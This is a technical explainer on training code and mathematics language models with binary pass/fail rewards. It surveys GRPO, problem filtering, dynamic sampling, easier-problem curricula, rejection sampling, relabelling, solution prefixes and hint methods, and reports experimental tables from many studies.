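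Comparing attempts can sometimes isolate the mistake. Suppose a group contains the correct program once and the off-by-one program 15 times. All 16 programs are identical until the last token of the fifth line, which is `1` in the correct program and `0` in the others. The advantages in a group add up to zero, since 3.87 − 15 × 0.258 = 0, so the pushes on the shared text before that token cancel. At that token, there is a push of 3.87 towards `1` and an equal total push away from `0`. The later lines also receive these pushes, but they hardly change if the model already gives them a probability close to 1.

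Real attempts usually differ in several ways at once. One might use `groupby`, another a `while` loop, and all of them might have different variable names and comments. If the only passing program is also the only one with a variable named `longest`, the update makes that name more likely too. These accidents average out over many groups because names have no consistent connection with passing. The update is therefore in the right direction on average, but it is noisy for any one group, and longer programs leave more room for noise. An error message or a score for each step could narrow down the cause, but a binary reward includes neither.

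### Why success is rare to begin with

One mistake can make a program fail, so small error rates compound. Suppose a program takes 200 decisions and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At 97 percent accuracy, the model passes only about once in 440 attempts, and fewer than 4 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain a pass. At 95 percent, it passes about once in 28,500 attempts.

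The decisions in a real program are not independent. A model that misinterprets the problem makes many wrong decisions at once, so errors concentrate in some programs, and more programs are completely correct than multiplying the probabilities would give. Models that reason before answering, or run their code as they work, can also correct mistakes. And many tokens involve no real choice, because the grammar allows only one option or several options would work.

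But exposure bias can make accuracy figures too high if they are measured as the model continues correct programs instead of its own output. The multiplication therefore explains why longer programs tend to fail more often, but it can't predict a particular model's success rate.

The tests have a similar effect, because a program must pass all of them. If a program had a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten tests and the results were independent, it would pass them all 35 percent of the time. If the tests always passed or failed together, the figure would be 90 percent. Real tests fall between these cases. A single mistake makes the off-by-one program fail four of its five tests, while the counting program fails only one. In groups where the attempts had different pass rates, Li and colleagues found that 47.2 percent of attempts passed some tests but not all.

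### How the cost depends on the base model

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* gives a mathematical account of how much the starting point matters. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and every question has exactly one correct answer. Let α be the base model's chance of giving that answer and ε the error rate one wants to reach. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of verdicts needed grows as

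(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the alternatives. If α is small, halving it roughly doubles the cost. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can do substantially better.

Learning takes an impractical number of attempts when the base model does no better than guessing. With k possible tokens at each of N positions, a random guess is right with probability k^(−N). For two options at each of 200 positions, the expected number of attempts, 1/α, is about 10⁶⁰. If a checker could confirm after every token whether the answer was still correct, the model could find each token in turn, and the number of checks would grow only in proportion to N. Ordinary tests can't do this because they need a complete program to run.

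Programming is easier than this setting in that many different programs can solve the same problem, so α corresponds to their combined probability, p. A real network can also improve on a problem it has never solved by practising on related ones, and worst-case results don't account for that.

The starting probability also matters in experiments. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with almost no initial chance of producing a chosen target text learned nothing from a sparse reward. The researchers had first used supervised training to raise or lower that chance. In a test that required a complete derivation, a model that had already seen the correct derivation reached about 85 percent exact matches after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10 percent.

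*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a training run needs. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. The key sometimes jams, and in a few puzzles it never works, so the player has to use a hammer. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often this switch appeared in the models' training data before reinforcement learning began.

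Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles, 138 for none, and 19 for some. None of the 90 runs whose original data showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions learned it. In those runs, reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn to switch tools was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and succeeded. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated this number from the base model before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% when the expected number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80.

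Counting successful attempts did not work as well, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the attempts were in groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, and the hammer was the right tool in about one problem in 20, so only about 20 groups could contain a success.

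The threshold of 35 groups applies only to these puzzles and this training method. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and with a lower learning rate they needed two to three times as many successful groups. Still, the number of groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems under all twelve changes the researchers made to the training method.

The experiment also shows that a behaviour can look impossible to learn when the training run is too short. With four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

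## Which problems should the model practise on?

The model learns nothing from a silent group, in which every attempt gets the same reward. One remedy is to keep the training method but change which problems the model attempts and how many attempts it makes at each.

### What one success costs

A model that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get one pass, which is 100 attempts at p = 0.01 and 1,000 at p = 0.001. The actual number varies widely by chance, so a 95 percent chance of at least one pass requires about three times as many attempts, 299 and 2,995 respectively.

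Suppose the developer samples groups of 16 attempts at one problem and throws away silent groups until a usable one turns up. The chance of a signal from the previous section gives the average cost:

| Success probability p | Attempts per pass | Attempts per usable group of 16 | Share of attempts thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 108 | 85% |
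| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,008 | 98% |

Discarding a group whose attempts all pass or all fail saves very little time, because the model has already generated the attempts. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that this typically takes about half the time of a training step. In their two training runs on mathematics problems, between 30 and 99 percent of the groups in a batch were all-pass or all-fail. The share doesn't necessarily fall as the model improves, since all-pass groups replace all-fail ones. In a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found that the share rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late in training.

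Very hard and very easy problems also limit how large the gradient can be. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the size of a problem's gradient can't exceed a constant times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. That factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5, about 0.1 at p = 0.01 and about 0.03 at p = 0.001.

### Filtering before training

The simplest filter runs once. The developer has the base model attempt every problem a few times, runs the tests, and keeps the problems with an intermediate number of passes. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule that keeps a problem if 2 to 5 of its 8 attempts pass.

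Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success probability on a problem. The rule keeps 82 percent of the problems that the model solves half the time, but only 19 percent of those it solves one time in ten, even though these are still quite usable in groups of 16 attempts.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives detailed numbers for a model that writes code. The model reads a description of a planning or scheduling problem and writes a program for a mathematical solver. The program counts as correct if the solver's result matches a reference value. The developers sorted candidate problems by the base model's success rate and then ran two stages of reinforcement learning, the second with longer reasoning:

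| Base model's success rate | What the developers did | Problems in first stage | Problems in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corrected the problem and solution, then used it | 313 (13%) | 263 (21%) |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | Used it for supervised training and reinforcement learning | 371 (16%) | 289 (23%) |
| Between 0.2 and 1 | Used it mainly for reinforcement learning | 1,343 (58%) | 690 (54%) |
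| 1 | Kept a selection, to preserve existing skills | 297 (13%) | 32 (3%) |

Another language model and human reviewers made the corrections in the first row. The developers accepted a problem only after a program for it had produced the reference value. A simpler filter would have deleted all of these problems.

Each update used 32 problems with an average of eight attempts at each. Zhu and colleagues also used eight attempts per task in their software-repair runs, and Xiong and colleagues report 16 for DeepSeek-R1. With groups this small, almost every problem at p = 0.01 or below gives no training signal on a given update, so the initial choice of problems matters a great deal.

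A filter that runs once also goes out of date. After a few hundred updates, a problem that the base model solved half the time may be easy, and one that it never solved may be solvable.

### Discarding silent groups during training

Dynamic sampling repeats the filter at every step. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The system draws a batch of problems, samples 16 attempts at each, and discards every problem whose attempts all passed or all failed. It keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of 512 with mixed results, and only then updates the model.

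The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for school students. Plain GRPO reached 30 percent. Four other changes raised the score to 42 percent, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. They added the changes one after another, so the eight-point gain from dynamic sampling may depend partly on the earlier changes.

They also report that the extra sampling hardly affected total training time. Their system waits for the longest responses in a batch before updating the model, so it can generate additional short ones in the meantime, and the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score. This argument depends on spare computing capacity while the long responses finish.

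Le and colleagues tested dynamic sampling with a fixed number of attempts and also with a fixed number of updates. They included GRESO, a method that uses a problem's training history to predict whether its next group will be silent and skips it if so. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
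| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of attempts | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| GRESO, same number of attempts | 29.6% | 35.9% |
| GRESO, same number of updates | 32.4% | 49.0% |

The filtering methods needed roughly three to five times as many attempts to make the same number of updates. Even then, they improved the small model by less than two points and the large one not at all. When the number of attempts was equal, the large model did far worse with filtering, probably because it had made so few updates when the budget ran out. Early in that run, it solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems in a batch. When 99 percent of groups give no training signal, filling one batch takes about a hundred batches' worth of attempts.

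This is largely because a silent group adds zero to the update whether or not the developer keeps it. Discarding it and drawing a replacement from the same pool therefore doesn't change which problems the model learns from on average. It mainly makes the effective batch larger, so each update is less noisy but takes more compute.

Silent groups can do harm when a training run adds a KL penalty, as many do. This penalty pulls the model back towards its starting version, even when every advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems on which a model had passed all of 512 attempts or failed all of them, and found that the penalty dominated the update on these problems. The system in *DAPO* doesn't use a KL penalty, so avoiding this harm can't explain its gain.

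*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result for dynamic sampling, which hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones. But the published method keeps or drops whole groups of responses, so the cause of the result is unclear.

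Other methods try to find useful problems without generating attempts that are then discarded. *LEEPS* (2026) selects problems that are likely to produce groups of attempts with both passes and failures, along with some whose usefulness is still uncertain, and samples attempts only for those. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores problems that recently gave a strong signal and mixes them with new ones, generating new attempts each time. Replay sharply reduced the number of groups that gave no training signal and raised accuracy faster at first, but the model levelled off at about the same accuracy as the baseline.

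### More attempts at harder problems

A developer can also keep the hard problems and sample more attempts at each one. Xiong and colleagues argue that many groups of attempts give no training signal because they contain too few attempts. Their 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved 26.5 percent of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt per problem, but 81.3 percent with 256.

Like Tajwar and colleagues, they aim to maximise log p, which gives each problem's gradient a weight of 1/p. That weight can't help when no attempt has passed, so their method applies part of it by varying the number of attempts per problem. One version samples in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the advantages by another 1/√p. A problem at p = 0.01 then gets five times as many attempts as one at p = 0.25, subject to fixed upper and lower limits on the number of attempts.

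The true p is unknown, and a few trial attempts at a hard problem will usually all fail, which gives an estimate of zero. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by combining results from earlier visits, with older results counting for less, and by starting from a prior guess. If the prior counts as one pass and one failure, for example, eight failed attempts give an estimate of 1/10 instead of 0. Another version needs no estimate and keeps sampling until it has a set number of passes. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with equal group sizes, for the same total number of attempts.

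Larger groups also helped in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a technical report on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, where they reduced the rate of silent groups by 17 percent. But making every group larger leaves fewer attempts for other problems. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text puzzles, small groups spread over many problems worked much better than large groups on a few.

Zhou and colleagues choose almost the opposite policy. Their method gives each problem a value based on its error rate and the model's confidence, then resamples the most valuable ones in each batch. They designed it to avoid putting much effort into extremely hard problems. This is tempting because a thousand attempts yield about one usable group at p = 0.001 but about 62 at p = 0.5. Using them on the hard problem makes sense only if the model can learn something from its solution that it can't learn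 from the easier problems. Zhou and colleagues report better results than existing methods, but neither experiment shows which policy is better for code, since both mainly concern mathematical reasoning.

### When every attempt fails, add easier problems

If p is effectively zero, neither filtering nor a moderately larger group will produce a pass. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case on a graph-search task in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, but they leave open whether their findings carry over to code.

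In one task, the model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a central node. It has to write the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one branch. The hard version has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of five attempts, and it never produced a correct path during training.

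They tried four methods. The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The second, VinePPO, scores each reasoning step by restarting the model just before and just after the step and comparing the success rates. If the model never succeeds from either point, the difference is zero, so this supposedly denser signal also provides nothing to learn from. The third, Rewarding Progress, makes the same comparison using a different model's success rate.

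Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, the fourth method, rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right. During training, the weights on failed attempts became very large, and the model began to repeat the same characters. Limiting the weights and strengthening the KL penalty made training more stable but produced no correct paths.

All four methods failed on the hard task. They all worked on a version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, so a simple implementation error is unlikely to explain the failure. For Rewarding Progress, Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helper models that could solve the hard task 65 or 85 percent of the time. The helpers gave a non-zero score on about half the steps or more, but the trained model still ended up repeating itself. The researchers suspect that the helpers behaved too differently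 from the model being trained.

Adding easier problems worked with ordinary Dr. GRPO. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs as well. The type of easy problem mattered:

- With two long branches, the model often explored just two branches and then committed to an answer, even on graphs with ten.
- With five very short branches, it could simply look up the answer in the list of connections and did not learn to backtrack.

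In both cases the average training reward stalled at about 0.5, because the model had learned only the easy half. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of graph in equal proportions, the model again learned the hard task. They recommend this mixture when nobody knows in advance which easy problems will help.

The same problem can occur in programming. If an easier version of `longest_run` used only strings in which all copies of each character are next to each other, training would reinforce the counting program, which fails on the full problem.

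Prakash and Buvanesh trained their model on easier and harder graphs in no set order. The easier graphs gave a signal first, and what the model learned from them made success on the harder ones possible. A developer can also impose an order, as Chen, Liu and Song did by training their parser on short inputs before long ones. DELTA, concurrent work on programming problems, used a similar strategy to get past zero reward. Both approaches, ordered and unordered, need easier problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

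### Learning from silent groups

Le and colleagues changed the advantage so that training could use all-pass and all-fail groups instead of avoiding them. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats mixed groups as GRPO does. It makes every attempt somewhat more probable in an all-pass group and somewhat less probable in an all-fail group.

The size of the push depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If H_t is the entropy at token t, H_max is the highest value in the attempt, and α is a small constant, then

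advantage in an all-pass group = α × H_t

advantage in an all-fail group = −α × (H_max − H_t).

The idea is that high-entropy tokens are often the points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. The method rewards these choices most after a success and penalises them least after a failure, so that the model can still try them.

With the same number of attempts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1 to 33.9 percent for the small model and from 49.9 to 55.1 percent for the larger one. The gain was sensitive to α. On three benchmarks, the small model scored 49.9 percent with α = 0.1, 46.8 with 0.05 and 45.8 with 0.3, while GRPO scored 46.8. Much of the improvement on those three came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without the entropy weighting, the method scored 46.9 percent, so pushing the model away from failures and towards successes had almost no effect on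 its own.

Entropy also doesn't show which token was wrong. Suppose all 16 attempts at `longest_run` are the off-by-one program, and the model is least certain at the `0` that causes the error. That token has the highest entropy in the attempt, so its penalty is zero. The other tokens get a small penalty, which barely changes their probabilities if the model is nearly certain about them.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes a different score, meant to estimate whether each token is correct. In training on silent groups alone, this score beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which trains on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. On two small models, the methods were within 1.1 points of each other on every measure, so RL-ZVP did about as well without a teacher.

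### A comparison on code

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* also reports a controlled comparison on its solver-code task, in which every run started from the same base model and lasted 200 updates. The standard method was GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The developers compared it with three changes:

- Downsample gave only two attempts to problems that the model had solved every time on its previous visit, and gave the attempts it saved to other problems, up to 16 each.
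- Replay replaced one failed attempt in a group that had no correct program with a stored correct program for the same problem.
- Virtual Reward used a fixed baseline of 0.1 in groups without a correct program, so that every failure got a negative advantage.

The table shows the share of validation tasks solved:

| Method | Before training | Best result | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.1% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
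| Downsample | 34.5% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Replay | 37.3% | 49.7% | 42.7% |
| Virtual Reward | 33.9% | 47.2% | 44.4% |

None of the changes beat the standard method's best result. All four figures in the first column come from identical weights, but tiny differences in parallel computation moved the score by more than six points. Given this noise, the gaps between the best results of the first three methods are too small to interpret.

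Late in the Replay run, the model's own attempts at a selected set of hard training problems succeeded 37.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.4 percent under the standard method. But this gain didn't carry over to the validation problems, where the score fell by seven points after its peak. Virtual Reward helped early on, but later the responses grew to more than twice the standard length. This fits the concern that training a model to avoid its failed attempts doesn't show it which attempts would succeed.

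The changes also had little opportunity to help in this comparison. In the Replay run, only about two of the 32 groups per update contained no correct program. Even those groups could give a signal under the standard method, because the reward scored some kinds of failure lower than others. Downsample had no effect until update 69, when problems began to repeat. The result is good evidence against large gains when the problems already suit the model, but it is weak evidence about runs in which most groups contain no correct program.

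### What a success rate leaves out

Every filter of this kind selects problems by how often the model solves them, regardless of why it fails. In the graph-search study, the model could learn all three kinds of easy graph, but only one kind led it to a method that worked on the hard graphs, and success rates alone would not have identified which.

The same ambiguity affects problems with no passes. The model may be one character away from a correct program, lack the necessary method, or have run out of space before finishing its answer. Some unsolved tasks have faulty tests that reject correct programs. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* partly addresses this by excluding attempts from the group's statistics if they reach the length limit or if the solver takes more than 120 seconds, because neither outcome shows whether the program was right. A filter that records only "0 of 8" would treat all these problems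 alike, although more attempts might be enough to fix a near miss and faulty tests need to be replaced.

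## What can be learned when almost every attempt fails?

On some problems, a model fails nearly every time however many attempts it makes, and the developer may have no suitable easier version. The current verdicts are then almost all zeros, but the developer may still be able to use any earlier correct program from the model, any solution somebody else has written, and whatever the failed programs compute.

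### Training on the model's own passing programs

In rejection sampling, the developer samples many attempts from the model, runs the tests, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest with the ordinary supervised loss. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, using each fine-tuned model to generate the next round of attempts. Its name comes from game-playing programs in which a slow search served as the expert and a network learned to imitate its moves.

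Both methods are closely related to the policy gradient, since REINFORCE with binary reward also trains the model to imitate the programs that pass. A small step of rejection sampling on fresh attempts points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, but it is larger because it isn't multiplied by the pass rate p.

The methods give different results when the developer takes many training steps on the same programs. A model that fitted the passing programs perfectly would write each passing program z with probability p(z)/p, where p(z) is the model's original probability of writing z and p is its original probability of passing. It would then solve that problem every time after a single round. But at p = 0.005, 200 attempts yield about one passing program, and the model mostly learns to reproduce it, even if it passed by luck. The training is useful only to the extent that what the model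 learns carries over to other inputs.

*Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO on code repair. The model receives a function's description and a version with a human-written bug, and has to return a working function. With 400 attempts in total for training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 12.0 percent to 24.7 percent with rejection sampling, but only to 15.6 percent with GRPO. Across the trained models, 78 to 98 percent of GRPO's updates had no reward signal. Unlike GRPO, rejection sampling can learn from a group in which every attempt passes, but neither method learns from a group in which every attempt fails.

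### Reusing old successes

Experience replay stores passing programs and trains on them again later, so that one rare success can contribute to many updates. Priority queue training did this with its ten best programs. The difficulty is that the policy gradient is an average over programs that the current model writes, and an older model wrote the stored ones. If μ(z) is the probability that the older model gave to program z, a weight of p(z)/μ(z) corrects the average:

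Σ μ(z) × [p(z)/μ(z)] × R(z) ∇log p(z) = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z).

This weight is a product over all the tokens, so small changes compound. Suppose the older model gave each token of a 500-token program a probability of 0.95 and the current model gives it 0.93. The weight is (0.93/0.95)⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 42,000, and the stored success has almost no effect. If the two probabilities were swapped, the weight would be about 42,000 and this one program would dominate the update. Developers can cap the weights or leave them out, but the update then partly trains the current model to imitate the older one. It could push a model that now solves `longest_run` with `groupby` back towards the loop, although both are correct.

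Zhou, Jiang and colleagues reduce this mismatch by choosing which stored program to copy. They keep a bank of verified programs for each function. The model trains on its own attempt if it passes. Otherwise, it trains on the program in the bank that is the fewest token edits away from the attempt, ignoring comments, formatting and the names of local variables. The training objective also includes an ordinary policy-gradient term.

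Suppose the bank for `longest_run` holds the loop version and the `groupby` version. An off-by-one attempt is one token away from the loop version, so the loop version becomes its target. The counting program is a single `return max(...)` expression and is closer to the `groupby` version, which becomes its target. Even when every attempt in a group fails, each one has a complete program as its target, as long as the bank isn't empty.

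The table shows the share of held-out bugs that each model repaired after 400 training attempts:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | Rejection sampling | Nearest stored program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.0% | 15.6% | 24.7% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 22.0% | 26.2% | 34.9% | 66.1% |
| 14 billion | 17.1% | 38.7% | 45.6% | 75.5% |
| 32 billion | 21.8% | 43.7% | – | 74.2% |

This comparison gives the method two advantages. The banks contained a reference solution as well as the model's own programs, and the 400 attempts don't include those used to build the banks. In a separate test on Tower of Hanoi programs, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues removed both advantages. The 14-billion-parameter model used 102 attempts to build a bank from its own passing repairs and reached 93.6 percent after 230 attempts in total, while GRPO reached 68.3 percent after 1,600.

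The held-out bugs were also in functions the model had trained on, so it could have memorised the right code. But memorisation explains only part of the gain. For the smallest model, 40.2 percent of all outputs were correct programs that weren't in the bank. That model also repaired 42.3 percent of bugs in 69 functions absent from training, compared with 9.3 percent after GRPO.

Using the nearest program as the training target beat using a randomly chosen farther one in all 14 comparisons. On failed Hanoi repairs, the base model gave tokens in the nearest program a typical probability of about 0.77, compared with 0.62 for tokens in farther programs. Adding a reference solution to every GRPO group, regardless of what the model had written, did worse than plain GRPO, and 9 of 48 such runs collapsed to zero accuracy.

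*Projected Distillation* (2026) applies the same principle to problems on which every attempt fails. It makes the smallest edit that corrects a wrong response, rather than searching a bank. It repeats this in each round so that the targets are updated as the model changes.

A bank of working programs still has to start with a success. In one test, the small model could repair only 0.2 percent of the bugs at first, but it had already written working versions of 39 of the 103 functions from their descriptions alone. Training with those programs raised the repair rate to 22.6 percent overall, and to 52.1 percent on the functions that had a stored program from the start. Those initial programs came from a different request about the same functions, so the model did not learn from failures alone.

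### Treating a failure as the answer to another problem

A program that fails its assigned problem is still a correct solution to another problem. On the five test inputs for `longest_run`, the counting program returns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the last output should be 2. If the developer changes that expected output to 4, the examples describe a different task, counting how many times the most frequent character appears. The program solves that task, so the developer can add it to the training data, paired with the new examples.

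The off-by-one program can be relabelled in the same way, with outputs 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1. The model is then trained on a pair in which a `0` at the end of the fifth line produces these smaller numbers. If it learns how that token affects the outputs, it may choose `1` when the examples have the larger outputs. The relabelled pair doesn't contain a solution to the original problem, so it helps with that problem only if the model generalises in this way.

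*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) applied hindsight experience replay, a method from robotics, to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output. A 220-million-parameter model first learned from known solutions to 400 training puzzles and from random variations on those solutions. Then, in each of 100 rounds, it wrote up to 24 programs for each of 400 new puzzles. The researchers stored every program that ran, together with the outputs it actually produced, and trained the model mostly on programs that matched more of a real puzzle's examples.

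| Version | Puzzles solved by any program found | Puzzles solved by the model's latest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59 of 400 | 49 of 400 |
| Relabelling, but no preference for closer matches | 58 of 400 | 38 of 400 |
| No relabelling | 42 of 400 | 24 of 400 |

The version without relabelling kept only programs that matched every example and stopped improving after about 30 rounds. Randomly changing known solutions, with no neural network, also solved 42 puzzles. The middle row shows why the preference helped. The model kept finding solutions but lost the ability to write many of them because relabelled programs crowded out the relevant ones.

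With a stronger model, relabelling made much less difference. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, used a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote ordinary Python, where CodeIt had used a small language designed for ARC. They fine-tuned it on up to 50 of its own programs per puzzle and then measured how many of the 400 training puzzles it solved with 3,000 attempts at each:

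| Programs used for fine-tuning | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Relabelled, chosen at random | 32.4% |
| Relabelled, the most accurate | 34.3% |
| Relabelled, half the most accurate and half the least | 36.5% |

Relabelling random programs was worse than copying the correct ones. The best mixture gained 1.8 points, or about seven puzzles, over correct programs alone. A likely reason is that this model already had many successes to copy, whereas the small model in *CodeIt* had few.

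Both studies define a task by its inputs and outputs, so running the program produces the new label automatically. Most programming problems come with a description in English, which someone would have to rewrite to match what the program does. *AgentHER* (2026) has a language model write new goals for failed agent runs and accepts a goal only if two other models judge with high confidence that the run achieves it, so the labels are only as reliable as those judgments. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving the goal unchanged. It turns a failed patch into a new task by applying it to the buggy code and having the agent repair the result, which tests can still check.

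### Starting partway through a solution

If the developer has a correct solution, they can give the model the first part of it, called a solution prefix, and have the model write the rest. The reward depends on the complete answer. Training ignores the prefix tokens, so the model learns only how to continue from them.

A longer prefix leaves fewer ways to go wrong. Imagine a model that nearly always writes the counting program for `longest_run`. With invented but plausible success probabilities, its chances might change like this:

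| Supplied part of the loop version | Success probability p | Chance that 8 attempts give a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| First three lines, which set up `prev` | 0.05 | 34% |
| Everything up to `else` on the fifth line | 0.5 | 99% |
| Everything but the last line | 0.99 | 8% |

In the third row, the main decision left is whether to write `0` or `1`, and the model gets it right half the time. In the last row, the model gets too much help, so nearly every group is all-pass.

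Beliaev adjusts the length during training to hold the average success rate near 50 percent. Every ten updates, the method draws a straight line through the two latest measurements and reads off where it reaches the target. If ρ is the supplied fraction of the solution and s is the measured success rate, then

next ρ = ρ₂ + (0.5 − s₂) × (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(s₂ − s₁).

For example, if supplying the first 60 percent of the solution gave a success rate of 0.40 and 65 percent gave 0.45, the next setting is 70 percent. Problems that looked harder at the start get a somewhat longer prefix, and easier ones get a shorter one. The prefixes shrink as the model improves, and in the last fifth of training the method forces them to zero.

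The experiments used mathematics problems only. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on held-out hard problems, always without a prefix and after the same amount of training computation:

| Method | Solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Prefix lengths fixed in advance | 36.2% |
| One prefix length, shrinking on a schedule | 36.8% |
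| Prefix length adjusted to hold 50% success | 48.2% |

Most of the gain came from adjusting the prefix length rather than from simply using prefixes. The exact target success rate mattered less, since aiming for 37.5 or 62.5 percent gave accuracies within two points of the best. The advantage over GRPO was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model but 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, so the method may help much larger models less. The computing budget excludes the one-time measurement of each problem's difficulty.

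### Hints that another model learns to write

With a hint in its prompt, the model still writes the whole answer. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints. When all eight of the first model's attempts at a problem fail, the second model receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model makes eight new attempts with each valid hint, and training uses the eight attempts made with the best hint.

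A hint that gives away the answer would produce passes but teach little. Xia and colleagues therefore measure how much a correct attempt τ depends on its hint:

reliance = log p(τ given the problem and the hint) − log p(τ given the problem alone).

They average this over the correct attempts. If p_h is the success probability with the hint and p is the success probability without it, they prove that

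p ≥ p_h × e^(−reliance).

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint (p_h = 0.5) and the hint's reliance is 2, its unaided success probability must be at least 0.07. The hint writer's reward is the chance that a group of attempts includes both passes and failures, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows. In practice, the researchers divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so the bound no longer applies directly to the number they use.

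The bound also implies a difficulty with hints, since a successful attempt has to depend more on the hint as the problem gets harder. If p is 0.001 and a hint raises it to 0.5, the reliance can't be below log 500, or about 6.2. The bound describes the model as it is now and doesn't guarantee that training on hinted attempts will raise p.

The penalty changed the hints. For a geometry problem, a hint writer trained without it wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and the model passed on 38 percent of attempts. With the penalty, the hint was 18 words long and suggested using a parameter and then eliminating it, and the model passed on 13 percent of attempts. For `longest_run`, the equivalent of the shorter hint would be "compare each character with the one before it" instead of the finished fifth line.

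A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 41.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, with no hints given during testing. The average was 42.7 percent when the model was trained with learned hints but no reliance penalty, and 44.2 percent when the penalty was added. Each training step took about 2.6 times as long as in GRPO, and 3.8 times as long for a weaker 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison used a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would have caught up given the same training time.

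### Revising a failed attempt from the inside

*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) works on mathematics problems that a model failed in all 32 attempts, using only the final answers and no worked solutions. It keeps the first 80 percent of a failed attempt and adjusts the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the network. Ten gradient steps make the right answer more probable and the original failed ending less probable, while a further term in the objective keeps the text fluent. The model then writes a new ending. If it reaches the right answer, the method converts the adjusted numbers back into the nearest real tokens and adds the whole attempt to the training data.

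About 40 percent of the problems yielded at least one correct attempt in this way. Guo and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its 6,580 unsolved problems alone:

| Method | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 32 attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 46.7% | – |
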